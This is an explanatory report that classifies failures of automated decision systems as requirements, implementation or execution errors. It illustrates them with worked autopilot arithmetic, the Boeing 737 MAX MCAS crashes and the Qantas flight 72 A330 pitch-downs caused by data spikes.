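# How automated decisions go wrong: requirements, implementation and execution errors in navigation, flight control and medicine

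## Automated decisions and three ways they go wrong

An automated decision is a choice or recommendation that a machine produces in a mental task a person used to do. Mental tasks are perceiving, calculating, judging, planning or choosing, as opposed to moving or shaping things. For example, an autopilot works out when to end a descent, a radiotherapy program calculates how long the beam should stay on, and hospital software picks out the patients who should get extra care. Pilots, physicists and nurses used to do this work with charts and experience, and in many places still do part of it.

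Automated decisions sometimes go wrong, for three basic reasons. People may have asked the machine for the wrong thing. They may have asked for the right thing and then built a machine that does something else. Or the machine may have been sound but run on bad data or broken hardware. A check that reliably finds one of these mistakes can be useless against another.

### What it means to automate a mental task

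*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that people can hand to a machine into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. An autopilot at the end of a descent goes through all four. A sensor measures the air pressure outside. A computer converts the pressure into a height and uses the rate of descent to predict where the aircraft will be some seconds later. It then chooses when to raise the nose. Finally, motors raise the nose by moving the elevators, which are hinged surfaces on the tail.

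A pilot flying by hand does the mental work of measuring, predicting and selecting, and the physical work of moving the elevators. A machine that only moved the elevators would be in the same category as cranes and welding robots, whose hazards are of a different kind from those of machines that make decisions.

Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. Parasuraman and his co-authors use a ten-level scale for the choice of action. At the lowest level, the computer offers no help. Around the middle, it suggests one option and waits for a person to approve it, and at the highest level it acts without consulting anyone. A recommendation therefore counts as an automated decision too. For example, a machine may calculate a dose and display it on a screen for a nurse to confirm.

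Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Software and Computers* (2011) describes a shift from skills of hand and eye towards planning, monitoring and stepping in when the system behaves abnormally. People also still supply the machine with numbers, a role that is easy to overlook and that causes a good deal of the trouble described below.

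### From a purpose to a run on live data

An automated decision begins with a person's purpose, such as keeping an aircraft clear of the ground while it waits to land. Somebody then writes a requirement, a statement of what the system must do and under which conditions. Engineers turn the requirement into code and data tables, or into a trained model, whose behaviour comes from examples rather than a written rule for each case. The finished system then runs on a particular day and computer, with that day's sensor readings.

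Mistakes can enter when a system's requirements are written, when it is built and when it runs. In a *requirements error*, a requirement is missing or wrong, so a system that meets all its requirements still decides badly. The cause is often a specification gap, a situation that arises in use but that the requirements do not cover. An *implementation error* is a fault in the code, data tables or model that makes the finished system depart from a sound requirement. In an *execution error*, the requirement and the code are sound for normal conditions, but during the run the input is wrong or corrupted, the hardware is faulty or a signal arrives at the wrong time.

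Engineers have two families of checks, with confusingly similar names. Verification is checking that the system meets its requirements. They can do this by inspecting the code without running it, or by running it on chosen inputs and looking at what comes out. Testing every possible input is generally impractical, as Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), point out, so even a long series of clean tests leaves some inputs untried. Validation is checking that the requirements, and the system built to them, are right for the real use. (Avižienis and his co-authors use the word more narrowly, for checking the specification alone.)

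Verification checks a system against its written requirements, so it cannot expose a requirements error. A system that faithfully follows a bad requirement will pass. Validation checks whether the requirements themselves serve the system's purpose. Execution errors can escape both checks because they arise after the checks are over. Engineers can still prepare for these errors by deliberately introducing faults during testing and observing whether the system handles them.

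### An autopilot that levels off at 3,000 feet

Suppose a crew descending through cloud sets the autopilot to level off at 3,000 feet. The numbers that follow are illustrative.

In the requirements error, the autopilot was meant to keep the aircraft 3,000 feet above the ground, but the requirement gives the height above mean sea level. The ground under this part of the route lies at 2,800 feet, so when the autopilot levels off at exactly 3,000 feet above the sea, the aircraft clears the terrain by only 200 feet. A tester who compared the autopilot with its requirement would find nothing wrong. Near the coast, the error would cause no problem in practice, because the same setting leaves almost the full 3,000 feet. Engineers call this a hazard, meaning a state of a system that can lead to harm under certain conditions in the world, in this case high ground.

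The example of an implementation error assumes that the requirement is right and the ground is far below. An aircraft can't stop descending at once. At 1,500 feet a minute, it loses 25 feet every second. If the autopilot slows the descent gently, at a twentieth of the acceleration of gravity (about 1.6 feet per second squared), levelling off takes about 195 feet (25² ÷ (2 × 1.6)). Correct code therefore begins to level off at about 3,195 feet to stop the descent at 3,000 feet.

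A programmer could enter the distance for 1,000 feet a minute in the table row for 1,500. That distance is only about 85 feet, because the distance needed grows with the square of the speed. In a descent at 1,500 feet a minute, the autopilot would start levelling at 3,085 feet and the aircraft would sink to about 2,890 feet before it stopped descending, 110 feet lower than the requirement allows. Verification can catch this error if somebody tests a descent at 1,500 feet a minute, but a test at 1,000 would pass.

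A barometric altimeter measures air pressure and converts it into height by comparing it with the pressure at sea level. Sea-level pressure changes with the weather, so someone has to enter the current value, which pilots call the QNH. If the true value is 993 hectopascals (hPa) but the altimeter is still on 1013, the standard setting that crews use at cruising heights, the setting is 20 hPa too high. Close to sea level, pressure falls by one hectopascal for roughly every 27 or 28 feet of climb, so the altimeter reads about 550 feet too high. When it shows 3,000 feet, the aircraft is at about 2,450. In this execution error, the requirement, the code and the computer's arithmetic were all correct, but the pressure setting supplied from outside was wrong.

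Something very similar happened on 23 May 2022, on a flight from Stockholm to Paris-Charles de Gaulle. *Serious incident to the Airbus A320 registered 9H-EMU operated by AirHub* describes the flight in an account by BEA, France's air accident investigators. The runway's instrument landing system, which guides aircraft down by radio beam, was out of use because of work on it. The crew instead flew a satellite approach, with vertical guidance from barometric height, through a rain shower that severely cut visibility.

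The controller gave the crew 1011 hPa when the true value was 1001, and the aircraft continued 260 feet below the correct altitudes, according to AeroInside's *Getjet Malta A320 at Paris on May 23rd 2022*, which draws on the preliminary report. Doubling the pressure error would give 520 feet, fairly close to the 550 in the worked example. The crew read 1011 back several times, while other aircraft received the correct figure. The aircraft descended to 6 feet above the ground at its lowest point, according to FlightGlobal.

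### The same mistakes in engineers' terms

This report uses "requirements error", "implementation error" and "execution error" as working labels, which no standard defines. Engineers who study dependable systems use more precise terms and give the word "error" a different meaning.

Avižienis and colleagues distinguish a fault, an error and a failure. A failure occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. In the overshoot example, the wrong table entry is the fault. It lies dormant as long as every descent is slow. A descent at 1,500 feet a minute activates it, and the computer then holds a levelling distance of 85 feet instead of 195. That wrong value is the error. The failure occurs when the aircraft sinks through 3,000 feet. In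 these terms, a "requirements error" is a fault, and so is a wrong pressure setting.

In their account, a service can fail because it does not comply with its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. They class either kind of fault as a development fault if it enters before the system goes into service. Faults that arise during use are operational faults. Some of these are physical, such as a deteriorating component. Others come from outside, through the system's interaction with people and its surroundings. These include wrong parameter settings, which the paper calls configuration faults. The full scheme has 31 likely combinations of fault properties.

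IEC 61508, the international standard on the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems, classifies failures differently, as random hardware failures or systematic failures. Ladkin (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, quotes the definitions from its 2010 edition. A random hardware failure occurs at a random time and results from degradation in the hardware, which Ladkin glosses as "your kit breaks". A systematic failure is deterministically related to a cause. Only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures, documentation or something similar can eliminate it, so replacing a part with an identical one usually does not help.

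The standard treats these two classes as exhaustive and separates them for a statistical reason. Engineers can measure the rates at which components wear out. *Failures and Failure Classification*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, explains that the rate may be constant during a component's useful life but varies in the early burn-in period and again as the component wears out. Engineers can use such rates to make reasonably accurate predictions, but nobody can reliably calculate the chance that a requirement left out high ground.

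Requirements errors and implementation errors both lead to systematic failures. Execution errors can lead to either systematic failures or random hardware failures. A pressure sensor that wears out in flight produces a random hardware failure. A controller who reads out the wrong pressure produces a systematic failure, because no hardware has degraded and IEC 61508 lists human error in operation among the causes of systematic failure. Under the standard, a slip of this sort calls for a change of procedure, even if people would ordinarily call it a one-off.

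| Label | Where it enters | Avižienis and colleagues | IEC 61508 | Level-off example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements error | Between purpose and written requirement | Development fault in the specification | Systematic | Height above sea level, over ground at 2,800 feet |
| Implementation error | Between requirement and code, data table or model | Development fault in the design or software | Systematic | Wrong table entry, 110 feet of overshoot |
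| Execution error | During the run | Operational fault, either physical or from outside | Random if hardware degrades, otherwise systematic | 1013 hPa entered for 993, about 550 feet too low |

The official terms are less settled than a table suggests. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aviation, rail and car industries, notes that definitions of "fault" and "error" vary with the domain and the reference. Usage differs even within the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes the standard IEC 61508. The entry for *systematic failure* (2014) in Electropedia, the commission's online vocabulary, repeats the standard's wording, but Ladkin points to a conflicting definition in another part of the vocabulary, written by a different committee. The terms may change again with the third edition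 of the standard's definitions, which is in its last round of voting until 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026).

### One crash, three errors

Real accidents seldom involve only one mistake. A single flight could combine smaller versions of all three. The ground lies at 2,800 feet and the requirement gives the height above sea level, which leaves a margin of 200 feet. The wrong table entry reduces the margin by 110 feet, and a pressure setting 5 hPa too high reduces it by about 135 more. Together these errors total about 245 feet, which is more than the margin, so the aircraft hits the ground.

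Correcting any one of the three errors would have kept the aircraft from hitting the ground. It would have cleared the ground by 65 feet with the right table entry, or by 90 feet with the right pressure setting. If the requirement had specified height above the ground, the clearance would have been more than 2,700 feet, and nobody would have noticed the other two errors. An investigator who stopped at the pressure setting would have found a true cause but left two others in service. Avižienis and colleagues observe that system failures often turn out, on later examination, to involve several coexisting faults.

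All three errors caused the crash, since it would not have happened if any one of them had been absent. Asking which error to correct first is therefore more useful than asking which one was the cause. Here it is clearly the requirement error, because correcting it restores a margin that absorbs the other two.

Another difficulty is that the label depends on where the investigator draws the boundary of the system. In the Paris approach, the altimeter correctly converted pressure to height from the setting it had, so nothing went wrong if the system is the altimeter alone. If the system is the aircraft with its guidance computers, the 1011 was a bad input from outside, and the event is an execution error.

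If we count the crew and their procedures as part of the system, the flight exposed a requirements error, because the procedures did not guard against a wrong pressure setting from a controller. BEA's *Transmission of incorrect altimeter setting (QNH) by air traffic controller* (2024), a safety leaflet, records that the crew did not check the setting against another source, and that neither the airline's nor the manufacturer's procedures required them to. According to FlightGlobal, the investigators believe that the prevalence of instrument landings had hidden this weakness.

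In fault theory, when one system supplies another, the supplier's failure is a fault for the receiver. The air traffic service's failure, passing on the wrong pressure, was therefore an external fault for the aircraft. An external fault can do harm only if the receiving system has an internal weakness that lets it through, and the missing cross-check was such a weakness. Somebody has to judge how far back to trace the chain of causes, which is presumably why a fault is defined as an "adjudged" cause.

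The choice of boundary also determines who has to act. Classing the failure as an execution error in the aircraft's guidance leaves the manufacturer little to repair, since the computers worked. If it is instead a requirements error in the approach procedure, the airline and the manufacturer can add a specific requirement to compare the controller's figure with a second source before using it to descend.

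## The Boeing 737 MAX: software that did what its requirements said

A function in the Boeing 737 MAX's flight control computer could push the nose down by itself. Its safety depended on the crew recognising the movement and countering it within seconds, and this assumption was the requirements error. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. All 346 people on the two aircraft died. On both flights, a wrong sensor reading set off the function, which then moved the tail as its requirements described.

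### What MCAS was for

The MAX is a later version of the 737 Next Generation (NG), with larger engines in redesigned casings. Boeing's early tests showed that these engines pushed the nose up at a high angle of attack, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift.

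*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) judges that, without modification, the aircraft might have failed US rules on handling. The report is by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from NASA, nine foreign aviation authorities and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US aircraft. Boeing changed the aerodynamics and added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

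MCAS lowered the nose by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots normally use the stabiliser for trim, setting it so that the aircraft holds its attitude without a constant push or pull on the control column. They raise and lower the nose from moment to moment with the elevators. MCAS instead used the stabiliser to change how heavy the column felt. The panel believed that if FAA specialists had fully understood this new use, they would probably have demanded a separate analysis, which would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevators.

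On the ten-level scale of Parasuraman and colleagues, MCAS belonged at the top.

### From one sensor reading to a nose-down command

MCAS acted only when the autopilot was off and the flaps, panels that extend from the wings for take-off and landing, were fully retracted. The measured angle of attack also had to be above a threshold that varied with the Mach number, the ratio of the aircraft's speed to the speed of sound.

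The 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose. A high reading from either could trigger MCAS, even if the other showed a normal angle. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no voting between the sensors, so the computer could not reject a bad reading by comparing the two.

Once active, MCAS turned the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second. The first movement on Lion Air 610 lasted about ten seconds and took the stabiliser from 6.1 to 3.8 units on the trim scale, according to the final report by Indonesia's accident investigators (KNKT, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report*, 2019). One unit is about one degree, so the stabiliser moved roughly 2.3 degrees.

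If the angle of attack then fell below the threshold, MCAS returned the stabiliser to where it had been. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement at any time with electric trim switches on their control wheels. But if they used the switches and the measured angle stayed high, MCAS waited five seconds and pushed the nose down again.

This logic works when the angle really is too high, because lowering the nose reduces the angle and MCAS then stops. With a sensor stuck 20 degrees too high, the measured angle may never fall below the threshold, so MCAS keeps starting again. If each activation moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees and the pilot reverses only 1.5, the stabiliser is 4 degrees further nose-down after four rounds, although no single movement exceeded its limit. On Lion Air 610, the pilots' first correction moved the stabiliser only from 3.8 to 4.7 units. In its review of the aircraft's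 design, FAA (2021) listed the single sensor as the first safety issue and the repeated commands after a reset as the second.

### A wider requirement and an old safety assessment

Boeing first wanted MCAS for steep, tightening turns at high speed. The company's engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly because a similar function was already flying on a military tanker based on the Boeing 767. The early requirements, known as Revision C, contained a table of stabiliser movements for high speeds only.

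Flight tests then showed that the MAX also behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 Boeing decided to extend MCAS to cover this, and added low-speed values to the table in Revision D. Air exerts less force on the tail at low speed, so the stabiliser has to turn further for the same effect. The usual figures for the maximum movement in one activation are 0.6 degrees in the original version and 2.5 degrees in the extended one, about four times as much. The 2.3 units recorded on Lion Air 610 fit the larger figure.

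The larger limit also made the outcome depend more on how quickly the crew reacted. At 0.27 degrees per second, a movement of 0.6 degrees takes about 2.2 seconds and ends before most pilots could react. A movement of 2.5 degrees takes more than nine seconds, and every second of delay leaves the aircraft further out of trim.

The FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E of the requirements. Boeing's system safety assessment stayed at Revision C, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software after that revision. Boeing had reasoned that high speed was the critical case and that extending MCAS to low speeds therefore needed no new assessment.

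According to the NTSB, pilots flew the revised function in a motion simulator, and Boeing concluded from these trials that the hazard rating could stay the same. But the trials used the same assumptions as before about what a failure would look like, so they could not show that those assumptions were wrong.

Boeing also missed the problem in a separate analysis of combined failures. That analysis covered the worst case for the angle-of-attack sensors, in which one fails completely while the other gives a wrong value. Boeing had already rated this case catastrophic, so it saw no need to repeat the analysis after adding MCAS. It did not separately analyse the case where one sensor gives a wrong value while the other works, which seemed less severe. With MCAS on board, that failure was enough to start the chain of events in both crashes.

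The rules for certifying a new version of an old aircraft made the gap easier to miss. Under these rules, the review covers whatever the manufacturer has changed and whatever the change affects. The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the NG and MCAS did not affect them, so they fell outside the review, even though MCAS depended on them. The panel recommended that reviews also cover parts that affect a change.

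### Four seconds to respond

Under FAA guidance, test pilots wait before correcting a simulated malfunction, to imitate an ordinary crew. They often allow one second to recognise the problem and three more to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review observed that manufacturers appear to have turned this advice for test flights into a design assumption. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would move the stabiliser a little over one degree in four seconds, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome without trouble.

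The panel found no studies that supported the four-second figure. In FAA experiments, private pilots sometimes needed many seconds or even minutes to recognise a malfunction and respond. In a NASA study, airline pilots were also much slower than the guidance assumes, even when they expected the event. The response times of test pilots who know exactly which fault is coming are a poor guide to how quickly a crew would respond on a routine flight.

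Boeing also assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser, counter it with the normal controls and trim away the remaining force at once. If the movement continued, Boeing expected them to follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. It therefore concluded that several false activations were no worse than one, because the crew would restore the trim after each.

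Boeing based its hazard rating on this expected response. US practice classifies failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. For normal flight, Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", meaning it might reduce the crew's control or increase their workload but should not be disastrous. The rating determined the safety standard for the equipment, procedures and training. Boeing therefore used its assumption that pilots would respond well to decide how much protection the design needed if they did not.

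Boeing rated another MCAS failure condition "hazardous", so it had to show a probability of no more than one in ten million. It multiplied the chance of a system failure by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight range. The system itself could then fail with a probability of one in ten thousand and still comply (10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴). The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the factor of a thousand comes from guidance on choosing flight tests and should not be used in such a calculation.

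Boeing tested its assumptions about pilots in a flight simulator. Its engineers made the simulated stabiliser run nose-down and watched how pilots responded. The pilots felt the column grow heavy and saw the trim wheel turn beside them. But the engineers had produced the movement directly, without simulating a cause. A false angle-of-attack reading would also have set off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude, which the pilots in the simulator did not face. The NTSB found that neither the simulator tests nor the written assessment had considered how the combined alerts might affect a crew.

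### Three flights with a bad sensor

On 28 October 2018, after repeated faults in the captain's speed and altitude displays, mechanics in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement read 21 degrees too high. KNKT found that the installation test had not exposed the error.

On the next flight, to Jakarta, the captain's control column began to shake at take-off, a stall warning that continued until landing. Alerts also indicated that the left and right instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. Once the flaps were in, MCAS pushed the nose down, and the crew trimmed it up again several times before they noticed a pattern. The captain then used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. When he turned the motor back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he switched the motor off again and the crew trimmed by hand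 for the rest of the flight. They reported the speed and altitude alerts to maintenance staff, but not the stall warning or their use of the cutout switches.

A different crew flew the aircraft the next morning as flight 610. The left column shook from when the nose wheel left the runway, and the first officer soon asked a controller to confirm their altitude. About two minutes after lift-off, the flaps were fully retracted and MCAS moved the stabiliser for the first time, for ten seconds. The pilots trimmed the nose up, and about five seconds later MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

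The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes. This happened to switch MCAS off, because one of its three conditions no longer held. The pilots had no way to know this, since neither the flight manual nor their training mentioned MCAS. They retracted the flaps, and over the next six minutes MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew countered each movement, though only partly for the last few. They had started the checklist for disagreeing airspeeds and never identified the problem as a runaway stabiliser.

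Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive. It described the repeated nose-down movements and told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them in the cutout position for the rest of the flight.

On Ethiopian 302, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees just after lift-off, 59.2 degrees above the right sensor's. The NTSB took these figures from Ethiopia's preliminary report. As on the Lion Air flights, the captain's control column shook and the instruments disagreed. After the flaps retracted, MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain reversed part of that trim. Five seconds later, MCAS trimmed nose-down again. He fully reversed the second movement, but part of the first remained uncorrected.

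The crew then discussed the cutout switches and evidently used them. These switches also disconnect the pilots' own electric trim, leaving only a wheel that they turn by hand. The wheel gets harder to turn as speed rises and as the aircraft gets further out of trim. The crew had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder shows two brief nose-up inputs from the electric switches, which suggests that the motor was back on. Five seconds later, MCAS lowered the nose again, and the aircraft dived.

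The directive's procedure could stop MCAS, but it worked well only if the crew had first trimmed the aircraft back with the electric switches. The Joint Authorities Technical Review later asked the FAA to make sure the runaway-stabiliser procedure stressed this step.

In fault theory, the false sensor reading was an external fault for MCAS, and the lack of any comparison with the other sensor was the internal weakness that let MCAS act on it. One aircraft's sensor had a steady bias, and the other's jumped suddenly. Repairing either sensor would have prevented one crash but left the weakness in every other MAX.

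### The alert that was missing

The MAX also had an implementation error involving the same sensors. Boeing's requirements called for an AOA DISAGREE alert on every aircraft, to tell the crew when the two angle-of-attack readings differed too much. But the display software made the alert work only on aircraft with an angle-of-attack gauge, which airlines could buy as an option.

A verification test could have caught the mistake by feeding two different angle-of-attack readings to an aircraft without the optional gauge and checking for the message. The same test on an aircraft with the gauge would have passed. Boeing's engineers noticed the mismatch in 2017, within months of the first deliveries, and left the correction for a later software update. A comparable test would not have exposed the problem with MCAS, because MCAS met its requirements.

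The missing alert mattered most on the ground. KNKT notes that AOA DISAGREE was not available on the Lion Air aircraft, so the crew who landed in Jakarta could not report it. Only the maintenance tasks for that alert would have led mechanics to the faulty sensor. In the air, the alert would probably have helped less. The pilots would have known which instrument to distrust, but MCAS would have kept trimming, and they would have had one more message to read. Repairing the alert could have prevented the crash of flight 610 by getting the sensor fixed before takeoff, but the requirements would still have allowed MCAS to rely on a single sensor.

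### Design, oversight, maintenance or crew

Investigators agreed on most of the mechanism but differed in what they stressed. KNKT considered the design and certification of MCAS inadequate. Its report also details mistakes by the crew and maintenance staff, though Broderick's *Lion Air Report Implicates MAX, Details Crew, Maintenance Errors* summarises its main conclusion as flaws in the flight control system that created the conditions for the crash. In the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), Jeffrey Guzzetti, a former head of accident investigation at the FAA, read the report as confirmation that Boeing had failed to ensure a safe design and that the FAA had failed to notice.

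The Joint Authorities Technical Review concentrated on oversight. The FAA had handed much of the approval work to Boeing employees acting on its behalf, including the approval of MCAS safety documents, which it had at first kept for itself. The Boeing unit that did this work had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that supervised it had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, for all of Boeing's airliner programmes. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on these employees. Descriptions of MCAS were scattered over several documents, and Boeing had removed MCAS from the draft crew manual in early 2016, around the time it was extending the function to low speeds. As a result, the FAA board that decided on pilot training did not fully know what MCAS did.

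The sharpest dispute concerned the crew of Ethiopian 302. Ethiopia's investigators blamed Boeing alone in their final report, published in December 2022, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). French and American investigators objected. The NTSB took the unusual step of publishing its own comments after Ethiopia left them out of the report, and complained that the investigation had paid too little attention to human performance (NTSB, 2022). A month later, it raised further concerns about several findings (NTSB, 2023).

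The American and French objection has some merit. The crew on the flight to Jakarta faced the same fault as flight 610 and landed safely, so what pilots did clearly affected the outcome. But the three crews who met a false MCAS activation responded in three different ways, and none of them, including the crew who survived, went straight to the runaway-stabiliser procedure as Boeing had assumed. Since all three missed a memorised procedure at first, it is more likely that the design relied on a wrong assumption than that each crew was at fault. The NTSB itself took this view in 2019, when it found that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots.

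### What Boeing and the regulators changed

Boeing said in a 2019 statement that the redesigned MCAS would turn on only if both angle-of-attack sensors agreed, and would activate only once in response to a false reading. The pilot would always be able to override its maximum movement with the control column. When two sensors disagree, a computer can detect that one is wrong but not which, so the safe choice is for MCAS to stay off. This suits a function that the aircraft needs only in unusual manoeuvres. Flight computers that compare several sensors have also acted on bad data, so comparing sensors is not a general solution.

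The redesigned MCAS relies much less on a quick response from the crew. Because it makes a single movement that the pilot can overcome with the control column, even a pilot who takes far longer than four seconds to respond has time to think. Boeing also revised its manuals and training. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, then cleared it to fly again in November 2020 and required simulator training for 737 MAX pilots.

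The NTSB made seven recommendations, which covered other airliners as well as the MAX. It asked the FAA to have manufacturers recheck every airliner whose safety assessment assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly, and account for all the alerts that might sound at once. It also asked for validated methods of testing such assumptions, and for cockpit systems that would show a crew which action to take first.

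In December 2020 the US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, including how the system can fail. In August 2024 the FAA adopted a rule that standardises how manufacturers assess failures in systems such as flight controls and engines. An advisory group had recommended this change in 2001, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review had urged the FAA in 2019 to speed it up.

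## Two Airbus upsets: flight computers acting on corrupted data

Unlike MCAS, which relied on a single sensor, the flight control computers on the Airbus A330 compare angle of attack readings from three sources. Even so, an A330 flying as Qantas flight 72 pitched down twice on 7 October 2008 because one of the three sources sent false readings. On 30 October 2025, an Airbus A320 operated by JetBlue also pitched down in cruise. Airbus then warned that solar radiation could corrupt data in the computers that move the A320's elevators.

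### Qantas flight 72

The aircraft was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet with 303 passengers and 12 crew. It had three air data inertial reference units, which supply other computers with speed, altitude, angle of attack and the aircraft's attitude. At 12:40 local time, unit 1 began to mix short bursts of wrong values, or spikes, into otherwise correct air data and mark the spikes as valid, according to *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB).

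The autopilot disconnected within two seconds. Stall and overspeed warnings sounded repeatedly, and the captain's speed and altitude readings fluctuated, so he flew by the other instruments. Two minutes after the first bad data, the aircraft suddenly pitched down to 8.4 degrees. The captain pulled back on his sidestick immediately, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It lost 690 feet in 23 seconds.

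The movement threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. It injured at least 110 passengers and nine crew, 12 of them seriously, and another 39 received hospital treatment. More than 60 passengers had their seat belts undone. A second, weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes later. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed 50 minutes after the first upset.

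### How the computers chose an angle

On an A330, the pilot's sidestick controls the elevators through computers. Three primary flight control computers share the work, with one acting as master and the others ready to take over. If the angle of attack gets too high, the master lowers the nose to prevent a stall. On Qantas 72, the pilots' sidesticks had no effect while the master was lowering the nose.

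For most measurements, the computers use the median of the three units' values. The median of 2, 3 and 50 is 3, and it would still be 3 if the 50 were 5,000. Angle of attack was an exception because of where the sensors sit. Sensor 1 is on the left of the fuselage, and sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. When the aircraft slips sideways, both right-hand sensors can be wrong by a similar amount. The median then comes from one of them, and the computer may reject sensor 1 even though it is the most accurate.

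Airbus therefore used the average of values 1 and 2. Because one bad value can still skew an average, the computers also compared all three values 25 times a second. If one differed from the median by more than a set amount for over a second, the computer rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight. In the meantime, if the stray value was 1 or 2, the computer used the last good angle for 1.2 seconds instead of the current readings. In normal operation, it also limited how fast the angle could change.

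When the 1.2 seconds ran out, the computer used the average of the current values 1 and 2. For that one sample, it applied no rate limit and did not check the values against the median. Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest the aircraft could fly on an old value during a quick manoeuvre, so it designed the algorithm to take a fresh value before holding one again.

This worked for almost every kind of bad data. A single short spike ended before the computer next read the data. If a reading jumped and stayed wrong, the computer rejected the unit after one second and used the other two from then on. It also rejected a unit whose reading drifted slowly, once the drift was large enough.

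### Two spikes 1.2 seconds apart

Two spikes from the same unit could get through if the first lasted less than a second, so that the computer did not reject the unit, and the second was present when the 1.2 seconds ran out.

Airbus reproduced the first pitch-down in a simulation with the values below. The table assumes that unit 3 agreed with unit 2.

| Time from start of first spike | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Angle the computer used |
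|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3°, the average of units 1 and 2 |
| 0 seconds | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3°, held from before |
| 1 second | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3°, still held |
| 1.2 seconds | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3° | About 26°, the average of units 1 and 2 |
| Just after 1.6 seconds | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° | Falling slowly from 26° |

The median at 1.2 seconds was 2.3 degrees, so a comparison at that moment would have exposed the spike. Instead, the computer acted as if the aircraft were close to a stall. Airbus had included the rate limit to keep sudden errors out, but once the false value was in, the limit slowed the return to 2.3 degrees. The second spike lasted about 0.4 seconds beyond the end of the holding period, yet the nose-down command lasted about 1.8 seconds.

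The elevators moved 10 degrees. Stall protection supplied four degrees, and a function that counters a tendency to pitch up at high speed supplied the other six. This was nearly the most the two functions could command together. A larger spike would have done less harm, because the computers switch off stall protection if the angle they are using exceeds 30 degrees. With unit 2 at 2.3 degrees, the spike would have had to exceed 57.7 degrees (2 × 30 − 2.3) for this to happen.

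The spare computers did not prevent a second pitch-down because they ran the same algorithm on the same data as computer 1. Each computer has two channels that make the same calculation separately and compare results. The channels read the spikes at slightly different moments, so their results diverged, and computer 1 lost control of the elevators after the first pitch-down. When another unlucky pattern of spikes arrived, the computers that had taken over lowered the nose again. The switching between computers had left the system in a more basic mode without the stall protection, and the loss of that protection limited the elevator movement to about six degrees.

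### Why Airbus missed the gap

Airbus had added the holding period to fix an earlier problem. The A330 and the related four-engined A340 were first given the angle-of-attack algorithm of the older A320, which did not hold values. On an A340 test flight in December 1991, readings 2 and 3 were both temporarily wrong, and the computer rejected reading 1, which was correct. Airbus redesigned the algorithm to solve this problem, but the redesign created the gap.

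Airbus's safety assessment had already listed a pitch-down that the crew could not counteract, caused by a falsely high angle reading, and rated it "hazardous". Airbus wanted the probability to be below one in a billion per flight hour. The assessment found only one way this could happen, two units sending wrong data at the same time, and calculated that this was rare enough.

Airbus told the ATSB that it had also considered spikes from a single unit and had concluded that the algorithm could handle them. It knew that spikes occurred on many flights, but had seen very few on any one flight. The unit's manufacturer had not included repeated spikes in its failure analysis. The engineers therefore had no particular reason to consider what a second spike would do.

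Testing was limited in the same way, because engineers choose tests to confirm the stated requirements and to try failures that somebody has already identified. The ATSB thought that nobody would realistically have tested two spikes 1.2 seconds apart without already suspecting a problem, but that engineers could probably have found the gap by trying all types of input in each mode of the algorithm, especially at transitions between modes.

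That would be a huge job for a whole flight control system, but it is manageable for one small algorithm. The computers read the angle every 40 milliseconds, so a tester could send two short spikes and move the second in 40-millisecond steps over a range of two seconds. At least one of these roughly 50 runs would have made the simulated aircraft pitch down, but it was difficult to think of using a second spike.

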